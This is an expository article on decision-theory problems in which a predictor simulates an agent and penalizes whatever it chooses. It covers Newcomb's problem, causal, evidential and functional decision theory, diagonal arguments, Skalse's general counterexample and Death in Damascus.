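# Environments that simulate an agent and punish whatever it chooses

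## Decision problems, decision procedures and predictors

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among possible actions. Some of its problems penalize an agent whichever action it chooses. In a simple example, a computer program faces two closed boxes and may open one. Before the program starts, an operator runs a copy of it on a description of this situation, notes which box the copy opens, and puts $100 in the other. The program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so it opens the same box as its copy and gets nothing. Rewriting the program to prefer the other box would not help, because the operator would run a copy of the new version and move the money. But a second program that runs after the $100 has been placed can collect it by opening the box that the first program leaves shut.

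An operator with enough computing time can simulate any deterministic program and punish whatever it chooses, even if the program does well elsewhere. People disagree about what such a loss shows about the program, partly from failing to distinguish the problem, the predictor inside it, the procedure applied to it, and the theory that the procedure follows.

A decision problem consists of a set of available actions and a rule that determines the outcome. In the simplest problems, the outcome depends only on the action and some state of the world, such as whether someone takes an umbrella and whether it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents problems as tables, with a row for each option, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. When someone has predicted the choice, the columns are the possible predictions. In the two-box example, the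 agent takes action a, the operator's copy took action b, and the agent gets $100 if a and b differ and nothing if they match.

The predictor supplies b by working out in advance what some procedure will choose. It can be a person, a brain scanner or a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, allow it to represent the agent with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation. Near-perfect prediction of a human being seems implausible, and the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* ask whether such a predictor could exist. This worry mostly goes away for programs, since anyone can predict a deterministic program by running it. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, observes that a punishing problem requires only that someone can compute what the targeted theory recommends. An agent could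 not use the theory unless this were possible.

A decision procedure is a definite method that takes a description of a decision problem and returns an action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that formalizing the idea of a good decision means defining a similar process, one that identifies the best available decision from a problem description. They accept that their ideal process could never run on a real machine, because they want it as a definition. But a predictor that simulates a decision procedure works only if the procedure can run and finish.

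A decision theory is more general than any of this. It is a principle of choice, and many different procedures can implement it.

### Newcomb's problem and three theories

The usual example for telling the main theories apart is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted her choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to one-box and is empty if it expected her to two-box. The agent knows all of this.

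| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory, or EDT, picks the act that is the best news. For each act, the agent supposes that she has learned that she performs it, updates her beliefs on that, and computes the expected utility. With dollars standing in for utility, the sums are:

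- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the value of one-boxing as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) The predictor doesn't need to be 99% accurate for this result. If its accuracy is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so one-boxing is worth more whenever q is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works the example in pounds with 95% accuracy and gets £950,000 for one-boxing and £51,000 for two-boxing.

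Causal decision theory, CDT, picks the act with the best expected causal consequences. Nothing the agent does now can reach back and change what is in the opaque box. Let p be her probability that the million is there. The same p applies whichever act she considers:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. An agent who follows this reasoning can usually foresee that she will two-box and that the predictor foresaw it, so her p should be about 0.01. She then expects $11,000, the same figure as in the EDT calculation. She disagrees with the evidential theorist only about one-boxing, which she thinks would have brought her $10,000, because the box is almost certainly empty and leaving the $1,000 behind would not fill it.

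Schwarz illustrates the case for taking both boxes with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. The friend signals "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her, but under EDT she does the opposite. However, one-boxers get a million and two-boxers mostly get a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem simply rewards irrational people. Philosophers still disagree after more than fifty years.

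Functional decision theory (FDT), introduced by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the newest of the three. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an action. She picks the output that would have the best results wherever anything computes that function, including in the predictor's model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but nobody who understands calculators would imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. So when the agent considers two-boxing, she imagines the prediction changing along with her act, except for the predictor's 1% error rate. She expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes.

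FDT gives the same numbers as EDT here, but for different reasons, and the two theories disagree in another standard case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Under the standard form of EDT, an agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under FDT she smokes, as she would under CDT. The lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision function, so she has no reason to treat its presence as depending on her decision.

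Much of the early debate about punished choices was framed in terms of two older theories related to FDT, timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky developed TDT, the earlier of the two. UDT grew out of Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum Less Wrong written while TDT was still unpublished. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, with access to its own source code and to a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and having to choose an output string.

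### From a theory to a procedure

A predictor cannot run any of these theories until somebody supplies a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares write the theories as the functions EDT(P, x), CDT(P, G, x) and FDT(P, G, x), where P is that distribution, x is what the agent has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what.

Sometimes the choice of P decides the action. Suppose an agent follows EDT in Newcomb's problem and starts out certain that she will two-box. Her expected utility given one-boxing is undefined, because it conditions on an event of probability zero. The equation in Yudkowsky and Soares excludes such acts, so she two-boxes. For the same reason, an EDT agent who starts out certain that she will one-box does one-box. Under CDT the prior makes no difference in this problem, because two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead. Skalse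 makes the prior part of the problem, so that the target is a theory together with a prior.

A program also needs a rule for ties. In the opening example, a program with no information about which box its copy took would assign each box an expected value of $50. Maximizing expected utility then permits either box, but the program has to open one, so its author must add a line such as "if equal, take the left". That line has no philosophical significance, but it determines where the operator puts the money.

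To fill the third gap, somebody has to specify how the procedure gets from a description of a problem to the quantities in the equation. This work is partly unfinished for all three theories. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified. Its calculations treat the agent's action as a single node in a causal graph, but an accurate description of a machine contains transistors and no such node, and it is not obvious what should count as "the action". CDT also has many formulations, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions. EDT has the zero-probability problem again, because if the agent is deterministic and the description is accurate enough, every act except the one she will perform has probability zero.

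FDT requires the agent to consider what would follow if a function had an output that it logically cannot have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists. Their equation works if the agent already has the right graph, but they describe how to construct one as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Writers also differ slightly on what question an FDT agent asks. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz has her consider what would be the case if FDT recommended one act or the other. The variable in the original equation is narrower, since it stands for FDT's output on one particular set of beliefs, graph and observations.

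These gaps matter when a problem contains a phrase like "a simulation of an agent running TDT". The phrase comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a Less Wrong post by drnickbone, who notes that there may be no single TDT algorithm, in which case the phrase does not specify a single simulation. The predictor could remove the ambiguity by publishing the source code of the simulated agent and of the agent making the choice, but drnickbone adds that each version of TDT would then do worse than others on the problem that matches it. A predictor always runs a procedure, so "the predictor simulates CDT" is shorthand for saying that it runs a particular program written to implement CDT, with one prior and one rule for ties.

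### Diagonal arguments

The opening example uses a diagonal argument, a technique much older than decision theory. A table with four rows of 0s and 1s is enough to show how it works.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row B | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Row C | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Row D | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The diagonal, in bold, reads 0, 1, 0, 1. Flipping every entry gives a new row, 1, 0, 1, 0. It differs from row A in the first position, from B in the second, from C in the third and from D in the fourth, so it is not in the table. The same argument works for any choice of rows, whatever they mean. Adding the new row does not complete the table, because the longer table has a longer diagonal to flip. Georg Cantor used this argument in 1891 to prove that no list, even an infinite one, contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. In 1936 Alan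 Turing used a related argument to prove that some questions about the behaviour of computer programs have no general method of solution.

For the boxes, let each row of the table be a decision procedure and each column a two-box problem, with 0 for opening the left box and 1 for opening the right. The operator in the first column has simulated procedure A, the operator in the second has simulated B, and so on. The diagonal then shows which box each procedure opens in the problem built around it, and flipping the diagonal gives the box that holds the money in each problem. Every procedure misses the $100 in its own column. Procedure D misses it only there and opens the correct box in the first three columns, including the one where A gets nothing.

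Cantor could take his table as given and then flip its diagonal. The operator has a harder job, because each column is a problem whose description mentions what a certain procedure does when given that same description. Turing's setting is closer to the operator's. Suppose a testing program could tell, for any program, whether it eventually stops. A programmer could then write a second program that gives its own code to the tester, then loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The tester is wrong about that program whichever verdict it returns.

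## How to build a problem that a given procedure loses

The operator in the opening example followed a recipe that works against any deterministic procedure. It has five steps:

1. Choose the target procedure and fix everything that affects its answer, including its prior and its rule for ties.
2. Write a description of a problem with at least two actions. Include the fact that a predictor runs the target on this same description and sets the payoffs according to the result.
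3. Run the target on the description and note which action it returns.
4. Give that action a lower payoff than at least one of the others.
5. Offer the problem to the target and to any rival.

The target returns the same action in step 5 as in step 3 and collects the lower payoff. A simple program can beat it. Suppose the two actions are going left and going right, and that one program always goes left and another always goes right, without reading the description. Whichever program takes the action that the target rejects gets the higher payoff.

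The recipe fails if the target never finishes its calculation in step 3. Step 2 is circular, but it can still be carried out because programmers have a standard way of writing texts that refer to themselves.

### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse's 2021 version applies the recipe to any decision theory, called XDT, which may permit more than one action. The agent can take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. A predictor has already worked out what XDT recommends here. The predictor left the opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it.

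| XDT permits taking | The opaque box holds | An agent following XDT gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, from the opaque box |
| only the opaque box | nothing | nothing | $1,000, from the transparent box |
| either box | nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000, from the transparent box |

If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers take $1,000 and leave $2,000 in the opaque box. If it permits only the opaque box, they get nothing, because that box is empty, and miss the $1,000 in the transparent one. Either way, someone who takes the other box ends up with $1,000 more.

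The result is weaker when XDT permits either box. A follower who takes the transparent box gets $1,000, the most anyone can get, because the opaque box is empty. But XDT also permits taking the empty box, so someone can follow the theory and do worse than a person who takes the $1,000. This case can't arise if the predictor runs a procedure instead of consulting a theory, because a procedure returns a single box and the predictor can always make that box the worse one.

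CDT can produce any row of the table, depending on the agent's prior. Let p be her probability that the opaque box holds $2,000. Nothing she does now affects its contents, so she values the opaque box at $2,000 × p and the transparent one at $1,000. If she is 70% confident that the money is there, she values the opaque box at $1,400. She takes it and finds it empty, because the predictor foresaw her choice. If she is 30% confident, she values the opaque box at only $600, so she takes the transparent box and misses the $2,000 in the opaque one. At exactly 50%, CDT permits either box, and the predictor leaves the opaque one empty. No choice of prior helps, because any prior that makes her willing to take the opaque box also leads the predictor to leave it empty.

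If the agent's prior changes, the predictor simulates her with the new prior instead. It can also predict an agent who revises her beliefs as she deliberates. She might notice that she is leaning towards the opaque box, conclude that it is probably empty, and start leaning the other way. The predictor only has to simulate these revisions until they stop, provided that they do stop.

An agent who knows that she follows EDT or FDT has less to guess about. She reasons that if she takes the opaque box, her theory permits taking it, and so the box is empty. She therefore takes the transparent box, which pays $1,000. The predictor foresaw this and put $2,000 in the opaque box. She can work all this out before she chooses, and she still leaves with $1,000 while a rival leaves with $2,000. Some people would reply that she still chose rightly. Another reply is that she and the rival did not face equivalent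 problems, and Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence to assess it.

Suppose someone notices this kind of loss and patches XDT with an exception for taking the opaque box in Skalse's problem for XDT. The patched theory, XDT′, collects the $2,000 that XDT left behind. But the predictor can build a new problem around XDT′. Its description mentions XDT′ instead of XDT, so the exception doesn't apply, and XDT′ reasons as XDT did, takes the transparent box and loses. A second exception would produce XDT″, which has a losing problem too.

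A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* compares this to Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true sentence unproved. Mathematicians can add that sentence as an axiom, but the larger set leaves another true sentence unproved.

A more general exception, "work out which box the predictor's target takes, then take the other one", has the same problem. It works if the target is a different procedure that finishes. If the target is the procedure that contains the exception, that procedure must work out its own answer and give a different one, which is impossible. A program that tries will start a copy of itself, which will start another copy, without end. No real computer can solve Turing's halting problem, but the same commenter says that an agent with a device that solves it could always win against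 a predictor without one, because the predictor could not simulate the agent.

### The problems of 2012

The idea appeared nine years before Skalse's paper, in drnickbone's *Problematic Problems for TDT*. People on Less Wrong who worked on TDT and its relatives hoped these theories would outperform CDT wherever someone else could read an agent's code or predict its behaviour. One easily invented exception is a predictor that leaves Newcomb's opaque box empty for anyone who runs TDT and puts $1,000,000 in it for everyone else. drnickbone dismisses that case as clearly unfair and looks for problems in which the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes.

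Problem 1 keeps the boxes and sums of money from Newcomb's problem, but a simulated agent's choice determines what is in box B. Before the real agent enters the room, the predictor simulates an agent running TDT on this same problem. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only box B, and nothing if it took both. The predictor explains all this to the real agent without revealing what the simulated agent chose.

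A TDT agent can prove that her decision matches the simulated agent's. If they both take two boxes, she gets $1,000, and if they both take one, she gets $1,000,000, so she takes only box B. A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already fixed, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. According to drnickbone, an EDT agent or any other agent not running TDT can do the same, by reconstructing the TDT agent's reasoning and concluding that the million is in box B. The gap can be much larger than $1,000. If the predictor put almost $1,000,000 in box A, the TDT agent would still leave it behind, while an agent who took both boxes would get nearly $2,000,000.

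Problem 1 gives rivals an advantage only if the target procedure takes one box. If the predictor simulates a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty. No agent can then get more than $1,000, which is what the CDT agent gets. *Identity and Quining in UDT*, a 2015 Less Wrong post, describes the same set-up with UDT as the target and calls it the "anti-Newcomb problem". UDT gets $1,000,000 and CDT gets $1,001,000, as before. The post's author notes in the comments that when the target takes both boxes, no theory can get more than $1,000.

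Problem 2 works against any target. The agent faces ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, and may take only one. Exactly one contains $1,000,000. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent on this problem and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it used the lowest-numbered one. A deterministic target always takes the same box, so the predictor puts the money in a different one and the target never wins. A target that randomizes can do only slightly better.

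In the simplest two-box game, randomizing is a good defence. If a program tosses a coin that the operator cannot predict, its copy tosses a coin too, and the money is equally likely to be in either box. The program wins half the time, and no rival can do better because nobody can work out where the money went. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* (2012), drnickbone accepts this and points out that it takes a new twist to show that another agent can do better.

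The predictor in Problem 2 puts the money in the box that the target is least likely to take, and settles ties by a fixed rule. It responds to the target's probabilities, not to the result of a single random choice, so the target wins only when it happens to take its least likely box. The ten probabilities add up to 100%, so the smallest is at most 10%, and it reaches 10% only if all ten are equal. If the target takes box 1 with probability 19% and each of the others with probability 9%, the money goes into box 2 and the target's chance of winning falls to 9%. If the probabilities are equal, the tie-breaking rule puts the money in box 1. A rival who knows that the target takes every box equally often therefore knows where the money is and wins every time. The target may know it too, but if it took box 1 any more often, the money would be in another box.

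With a hundred boxes, the target has at most a 1% chance of winning, while a rival still wins for certain. The argument is not specific to TDT, and a commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* restates it for any theory XDT and any rival YDT with enough computing power. The rival simulates an XDT agent to find the box the predictor chose, then takes that box. This does not cause an endless regress because the rival is not simulating itself.

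The predictor needs to know the probabilities very precisely. Another commenter suggests limiting it to running the target many times and counting how often it takes each box. Chance would then decide which box had the lowest count, and a rival could not foresee which. drnickbone replies that the predictor could inspect the target's code, see where it uses random bits, and prove that the probabilities are equal, or it could treat the boxes as tied if the counts after, say, a billion runs showed no significant difference. The second method might raise the target's chance very slightly above 10%. drnickbone admits that a proof could be hard to find for some programs, since a program can keep drawing random bits depending on the earlier ones, and the tree of possibilities then has no maximum size.

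The fixed rule for ties is just as necessary. In the comments on *Identity and Quining in UDT*, the author argues that a private source of random bits protects an agent from this kind of problem, assuming that the predictor penalizes each action in proportion to how likely the target is to take it. This is correct for such a penalty, because if the target mixes equally, every action carries the same penalty and all agents do equally well. But in Problem 2 a tie puts the whole prize in box 1, where a rival can take it. If the predictor chose among the tied boxes at random, the rival would have a 10% chance of winning, the same as the target.

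*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* suggests that in Problem 2, each version of TDT could compute a favourite number, 1 or 2, from its own source code and always take the box with that number. The money goes into box 2 if the simulated agent's favourite is 1, and into box 1 if it is 2. An agent who doesn't know which version the predictor simulated then wins half the time by taking its own favourite, and a CDT agent can't do better. In Problem 1, an agent could take both boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent, and otherwise take only box B.

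However, the predictor can reveal the source code that it simulated. In Problem 2, an agent that finds its own code there can do no better than choose each box with equal probability and win 10% of the time. Every other agent, including versions of TDT with slightly different code, takes box 1 and wins. In Problem 1, the simulated version of TDT takes one box and every other version takes both. The predictor can also disadvantage every version of TDT by picking one at random to simulate and keeping the choice secret. No TDT agent can then prove that it wasn't the one simulated, so in Problem 1 they all take one box and CDT beats them all.

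### A game against a rock

The post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* replaces the predictor with an opponent in a game. LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family of decision theories that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. The game is a symmetrical form of the ultimatum game, in which two players bargain over how to divide a sum of money. Each player names a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

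Some of the players in the argument are rocks with a number painted on them. A rock marked $9 is a player that asks for $9 whoever the opponent is. The best reply is to ask for $1, since any higher number takes the total over $10.

Take any agent X, and suppose first that it always gives in to the $9 rock by asking for $1. The problem that X loses is then the game against a copy of itself. The game is symmetric and the players are identical, so they have the same expected winnings. Together they never get more than $10, so X averages at most $5. But if the $9 rock replaces one of the copies, the other copy asks for $1 and the rock gets $9.

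If X sometimes asks the $9 rock for more than $1, it loses on the problem of playing against that rock. X gets nothing when it asks for too much and $1 the rest of the time, so it averages less than $1, while a rock marked $1 gets $1 every time. Every X either always gives in to the $9 rock or sometimes asks for more, so every agent does worse than one of the two rocks on one of the two problems. The argument compares averages, so it also covers agents that randomize, and it needs no rule for ties.

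The author expects an LDT agent to give in to the rock, because asking for $1 is the best reply. But the author argues that an LDT player can't copy the rock's success by asking for $9 too, and concludes that only "a truly natural $9 rock can win". An LDT opponent would notice if a player had decided to act like a rock, or had built a robot to ask for $9, and would refuse to give in because doing so would reward the tactic.

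Commenters pointed out that if a natural rock and a calculating player both ask for $9, and the opponent gives in only to the rock, then the payoff depends on how the player decides as well as on what it does. One commenter compared the game to a rule that pays $100 to everyone except those who have ever implemented LDT. The author replied that if playing against an LDT agent is not an acceptable test, LDT agents should not count as acceptable agents either. The author also proposed counting an agent as allowable only if playing against it is an allowable problem. The argument then holds for every allowable agent.

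The objection is strong against the opponent in the post, which treats two identical demands differently, but weaker against the argument as a whole. If X looked only at how much the other player was going to demand, and not at the reasons, it would give the same reply to a calculating player as to a rock, and the $9 rock would still get $9 from it. And when X refuses to give in, its opponent is a rock, which doesn't react to anything.

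Other critics questioned whether an LDT agent would always give in. In a discussion under *How to Give in to Threats without incentivizing them*, one cites a solution by Yudkowsky, in which the agent accepts an unfair demand only some of the time, so that making the demand isn't profitable. For example, if the agent gives in to the $9 rock 55% of the time, the rock averages $4.95. That is slightly less than the $5 that two LDT agents could each get by splitting the money equally, so the rock no longer beats LDT on that problem. The person who made the original argument replied that this agent loses on the other problem, because it sometimes refuses. Against the $9 rock it averages $0.55, while a rock marked $1 gets $1.

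The rivals in these examples also lose some problems. Two rocks marked $9 get nothing from each other, and the program that always goes left loses a problem built to punish going left. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite Skalse when they remark that it isn't realistic to demand that a decision theory get the highest possible payoff in all circumstances.

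For each procedure there is some problem on which a rival does better. This doesn't mean that there is a single problem on which every procedure does worse than some rival, and Skalse's boxes are not such a problem. Once the predictor has consulted XDT and filled the opaque box, one of the two boxes pays more than the other, and no procedure can do better than one that always takes that box.

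## Predictors that read whoever is choosing and predictors that read one fixed procedure

Skalse's predictor bases its prediction on XDT whoever is choosing, so an agent that follows a different procedure can earn more than one that follows XDT. A predictor that examined the actual chooser would punish that agent's choice too. The phrase "it simulates you and punishes your choice" fits both set-ups, but a deterministic agent can win only in the first.

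Write the payoff as u(a, b), where a is the action taken and b the action predicted. In the two-box example, the payoffs are:

| | Predictor expected left | Predictor expected right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens left | $0 | $100 |
| Agent opens right | $100 | $0 |

If the predictor reads whoever is choosing and never makes a mistake, then b always equals a, and the agent gets u(a, a). The only possible outcomes are the top left and bottom right cells, and both contain $0.

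Now suppose the predictor reads one fixed procedure, D, and D opens the left box. Then b is "left" for every player, so only the first column applies. The money is in the right box, and anyone who opens it gets $100.

| Agent | Predictor reads the player | Predictor reads D |
|---|---|---|
| D, which opens left | $0 | $0 |
| A program that always opens left | $0 | $0 |
| A program that always opens right | $0 | $100 |

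D gets nothing from either predictor, so D cannot tell from its own results which one it faced. The two predictors produce different results only when an agent that chooses differently has a turn. The operator in the original example acted as both predictors, moving the money whenever the author rewrote the program but leaving it in place when a second program came in.

The two cases differ in the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some". If the predictor reads whoever is choosing, there is a single problem in which every deterministic procedure gets nothing. If the predictor reads one fixed procedure, every deterministic procedure has its own losing problem, but that doesn't mean there is a single problem in which they all do worse than a rival. The problem that they all lose doesn't meet that description either, because every deterministic agent in it gets $0 and none does better than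 another.

All this assumes that the predictor can read everything that determines the choice. A player who chooses by an unpredictable coin toss still wins half the time, even if the predictor reads the player.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known problem in which a predictor reads the player comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) traces this version to a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham and notes that other versions go back at least to the ninth century.

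Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book. Someone drew it up weeks ago from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man knows this, and he takes being in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city.

Gibbard and Harper's version treats the two cities alike. Yudkowsky and Soares make Death a perfect predictor, value survival at $1,000,000 and charge $1,000 for the journey to Aleppo. With death in Damascus as the zero point, the payoffs are:

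| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Since Death reads the player, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur, and nobody survives in either. The two cells were equal with the boxes, but here an agent who stays ends up $1,000 better off than one who flees. Whether the loss they share counts against either of them is a separate question. The $1,000 gap doesn't depend on perfect prediction. If Death is right 99% of the time about people in either city, those who stay average $10,000 and those who flee average $9,000.

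EDT and FDT both recommend staying. An EDT agent treats staying as evidence that she will die in Damascus, and fleeing as evidence that she will die in Aleppo and waste $1,000. For an FDT agent, the entry in the book depends on a prediction of her decision function, so when she imagines a different answer, she also imagines a different entry. She expects $0 from staying and −$1,000 from fleeing.

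Under CDT, the entry stays the same whichever act the agent considers. Let p be her probability that the book says Damascus:

- Staying: (1 − p) × $1,000,000
- Fleeing: p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If she starts out 90% confident that she will stay, she should be 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 to her and fleeing $899,000, so she decides to flee. But this decision is evidence about what the book says. If it lowers her probability that Death will be in Damascus to 30%, staying is worth $700,000 and fleeing $299,000, so she would rather stay. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Gibbard and Harper describe the man's predicament: "Thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Philosophers call this decision instability, and Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, calls Death in Damascus the classic case of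 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways for a CDT agent to get out of the loop. She could ride to Aleppo while still believing that she will stay in Damascus. She could keep revising her beliefs until Death arrives. She could stop revising after a certain number of rounds and do whatever looks best at that point. Or she could reach beliefs that give her no reason to change them, and choose using a randomizing process that Death can predict but she can't.

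The philosopher James Joyce worked out a procedure of this last sort. *Cheating Death in Damascus* goes through it step by step, with life worth $1,000 and the journey costing $1. Because the agent regards herself as someone who maximizes causal expected utility, noticing that fleeing looks better makes her more confident that she will flee, and so more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. If she jumps straight to certainty, she will only swing back and forth, but if she moves in small enough steps, she ends up where the two acts look equally good.

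The million-dollar version has the same ratio of stakes, so it has the same resting point. Setting the two expressions above equal gives $1,001,000 = p × $2,000,000, so p is 0.5005. The agent thinks she is 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to flee, and both acts are worth $499,500 to her. The extra 0.05% arises because staying avoids the cost of the journey, so the two acts are worth the same only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus.

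Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do once she has these beliefs. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Joyce permits her to go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT settles only what she should believe. Armendt instead reads Arntzenius as recommending a mixed act, in which she goes to each city with the probability her beliefs assign to it. If she does this in the version from Yudkowsky and Soares, she dies every time and flees 49.95% of the time, which wastes an average of $499.50.

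### The causal theorists' side

Causal decision theorists don't regard the journey as simply a waste. The entry in the book was written weeks before the decision, and nothing the agent does now can alter it. If Death finds her in Aleppo, then the entry was Aleppo, and she would have lived if she had stayed in Damascus. An FDT agent has to deny this and say that if she had stayed, the entry would have been different all along, which is an odd claim about something written weeks ago. When imagining another choice, causal theorists hold the past fixed and let the prediction fail, while FDT agents hold the prediction's accuracy fixed and let the past vary. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to imagine a reliable predictor failing just when the agent changes her mind.

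Armendt also denies that instability is a defect. In his view, CDT evaluates the options by what the agent believes at the time, so its advice changes when her beliefs do, as a good adviser's would on hearing relevant news. He doesn't require her to reach the resting point before she acts, because deliberation takes time and she may have better uses for it. Joyce is stricter, arguing that she must take account of any relevant information that is freely available, and that her own changing evaluations keep supplying it until she reaches the resting point. Armendt thinks the two views differ little in practice. An agent who sees where her deliberation is heading can stop early and "just pick", since both acts will look equally good at the resting point.

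In Gibbard and Harper's original case, this seems a good answer. The cities are alike and the journey is free, so no procedure does better by staying than by going. Charging $1,000 for the journey makes the answer harder to accept. An agent who just picks might pick Aleppo, and she knows beforehand that she would then pay for the journey and die anyway. She sees the two acts as a tie only because her calculation gives her about a 50% chance of survival in each city, even though she is certain that she will not survive in either.

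Still, CDT allows her to stay. In Death on Olympus, another case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, CDT forbids the act that would leave her best off. Death again predicts where she will be, and travel between the two cities is free, but she can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

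| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, Olympus pays less than either city, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death always goes where the agent goes, so the agent actually gets $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus. EDT and FDT agents climb the mountain and end up $500 ahead. A causal theorist can accept these figures and still say that, wherever Death is, the climber would have done better in either city.

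### A coin that Death cannot predict

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a further objection to CDT. Suppose that for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose fall even Death can't foresee, and let it choose her city. This gives her a 50% chance of survival, where otherwise she has none. In the version with a $1,000 journey, the toss is worth $499,500 before she pays for the coin. But whatever she believes about the book, CDT values either staying or fleeing at $499,500 or more, so she keeps her dollar and dies. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the figure as $500,500, which is the same sum with the $1,000 counted as a reward for staying instead of a cost of fleeing.)

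The blog post *Dicing with death*, by a self-described friend of CDT, replies that the case depends on exactly what Death can read. When a CDT agent ends her deliberation undecided, something has to break the tie, and from her point of view this tie-breaker is a chance process like the coin. Ahmed assumes that Death can predict the tie-breaker but not the coin. The post goes through all four combinations, counting survival as 10 and death as 0, with d for the price of the coin:

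| Death can predict | CDT agent's average | EDT agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-breaker nor the coin | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better than EDT in the first two rows. EDT's scores assume that the agent buys the coin in the first row and goes straight to Aleppo in the second, both of which EDT allows. Only the third row, Ahmed's own, favours EDT.

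The post then questions whether CDT tells the agent to remain undecided in that third row. If Death can predict how she will break a tie, remaining undecided means certain death, and going straight to either city looks better. But as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks better. If she is sure that she will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better than tossing it, because it saves the fee. So her deliberation never settles on any option.

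The post suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or that it needs an extra rule for comparing unstable states of mind. By the post's proposed measure, deciding to toss the coin is the best of these states. Ahmed wanted this result, but CDT reaches it only with the extra rule. The post adds that the coin seems less attractive when tossing it requires a large sacrifice. An agent who had to give up both arms to toss it, and was confident that she would, might well wonder why she shouldn't go to Aleppo instead and keep them.

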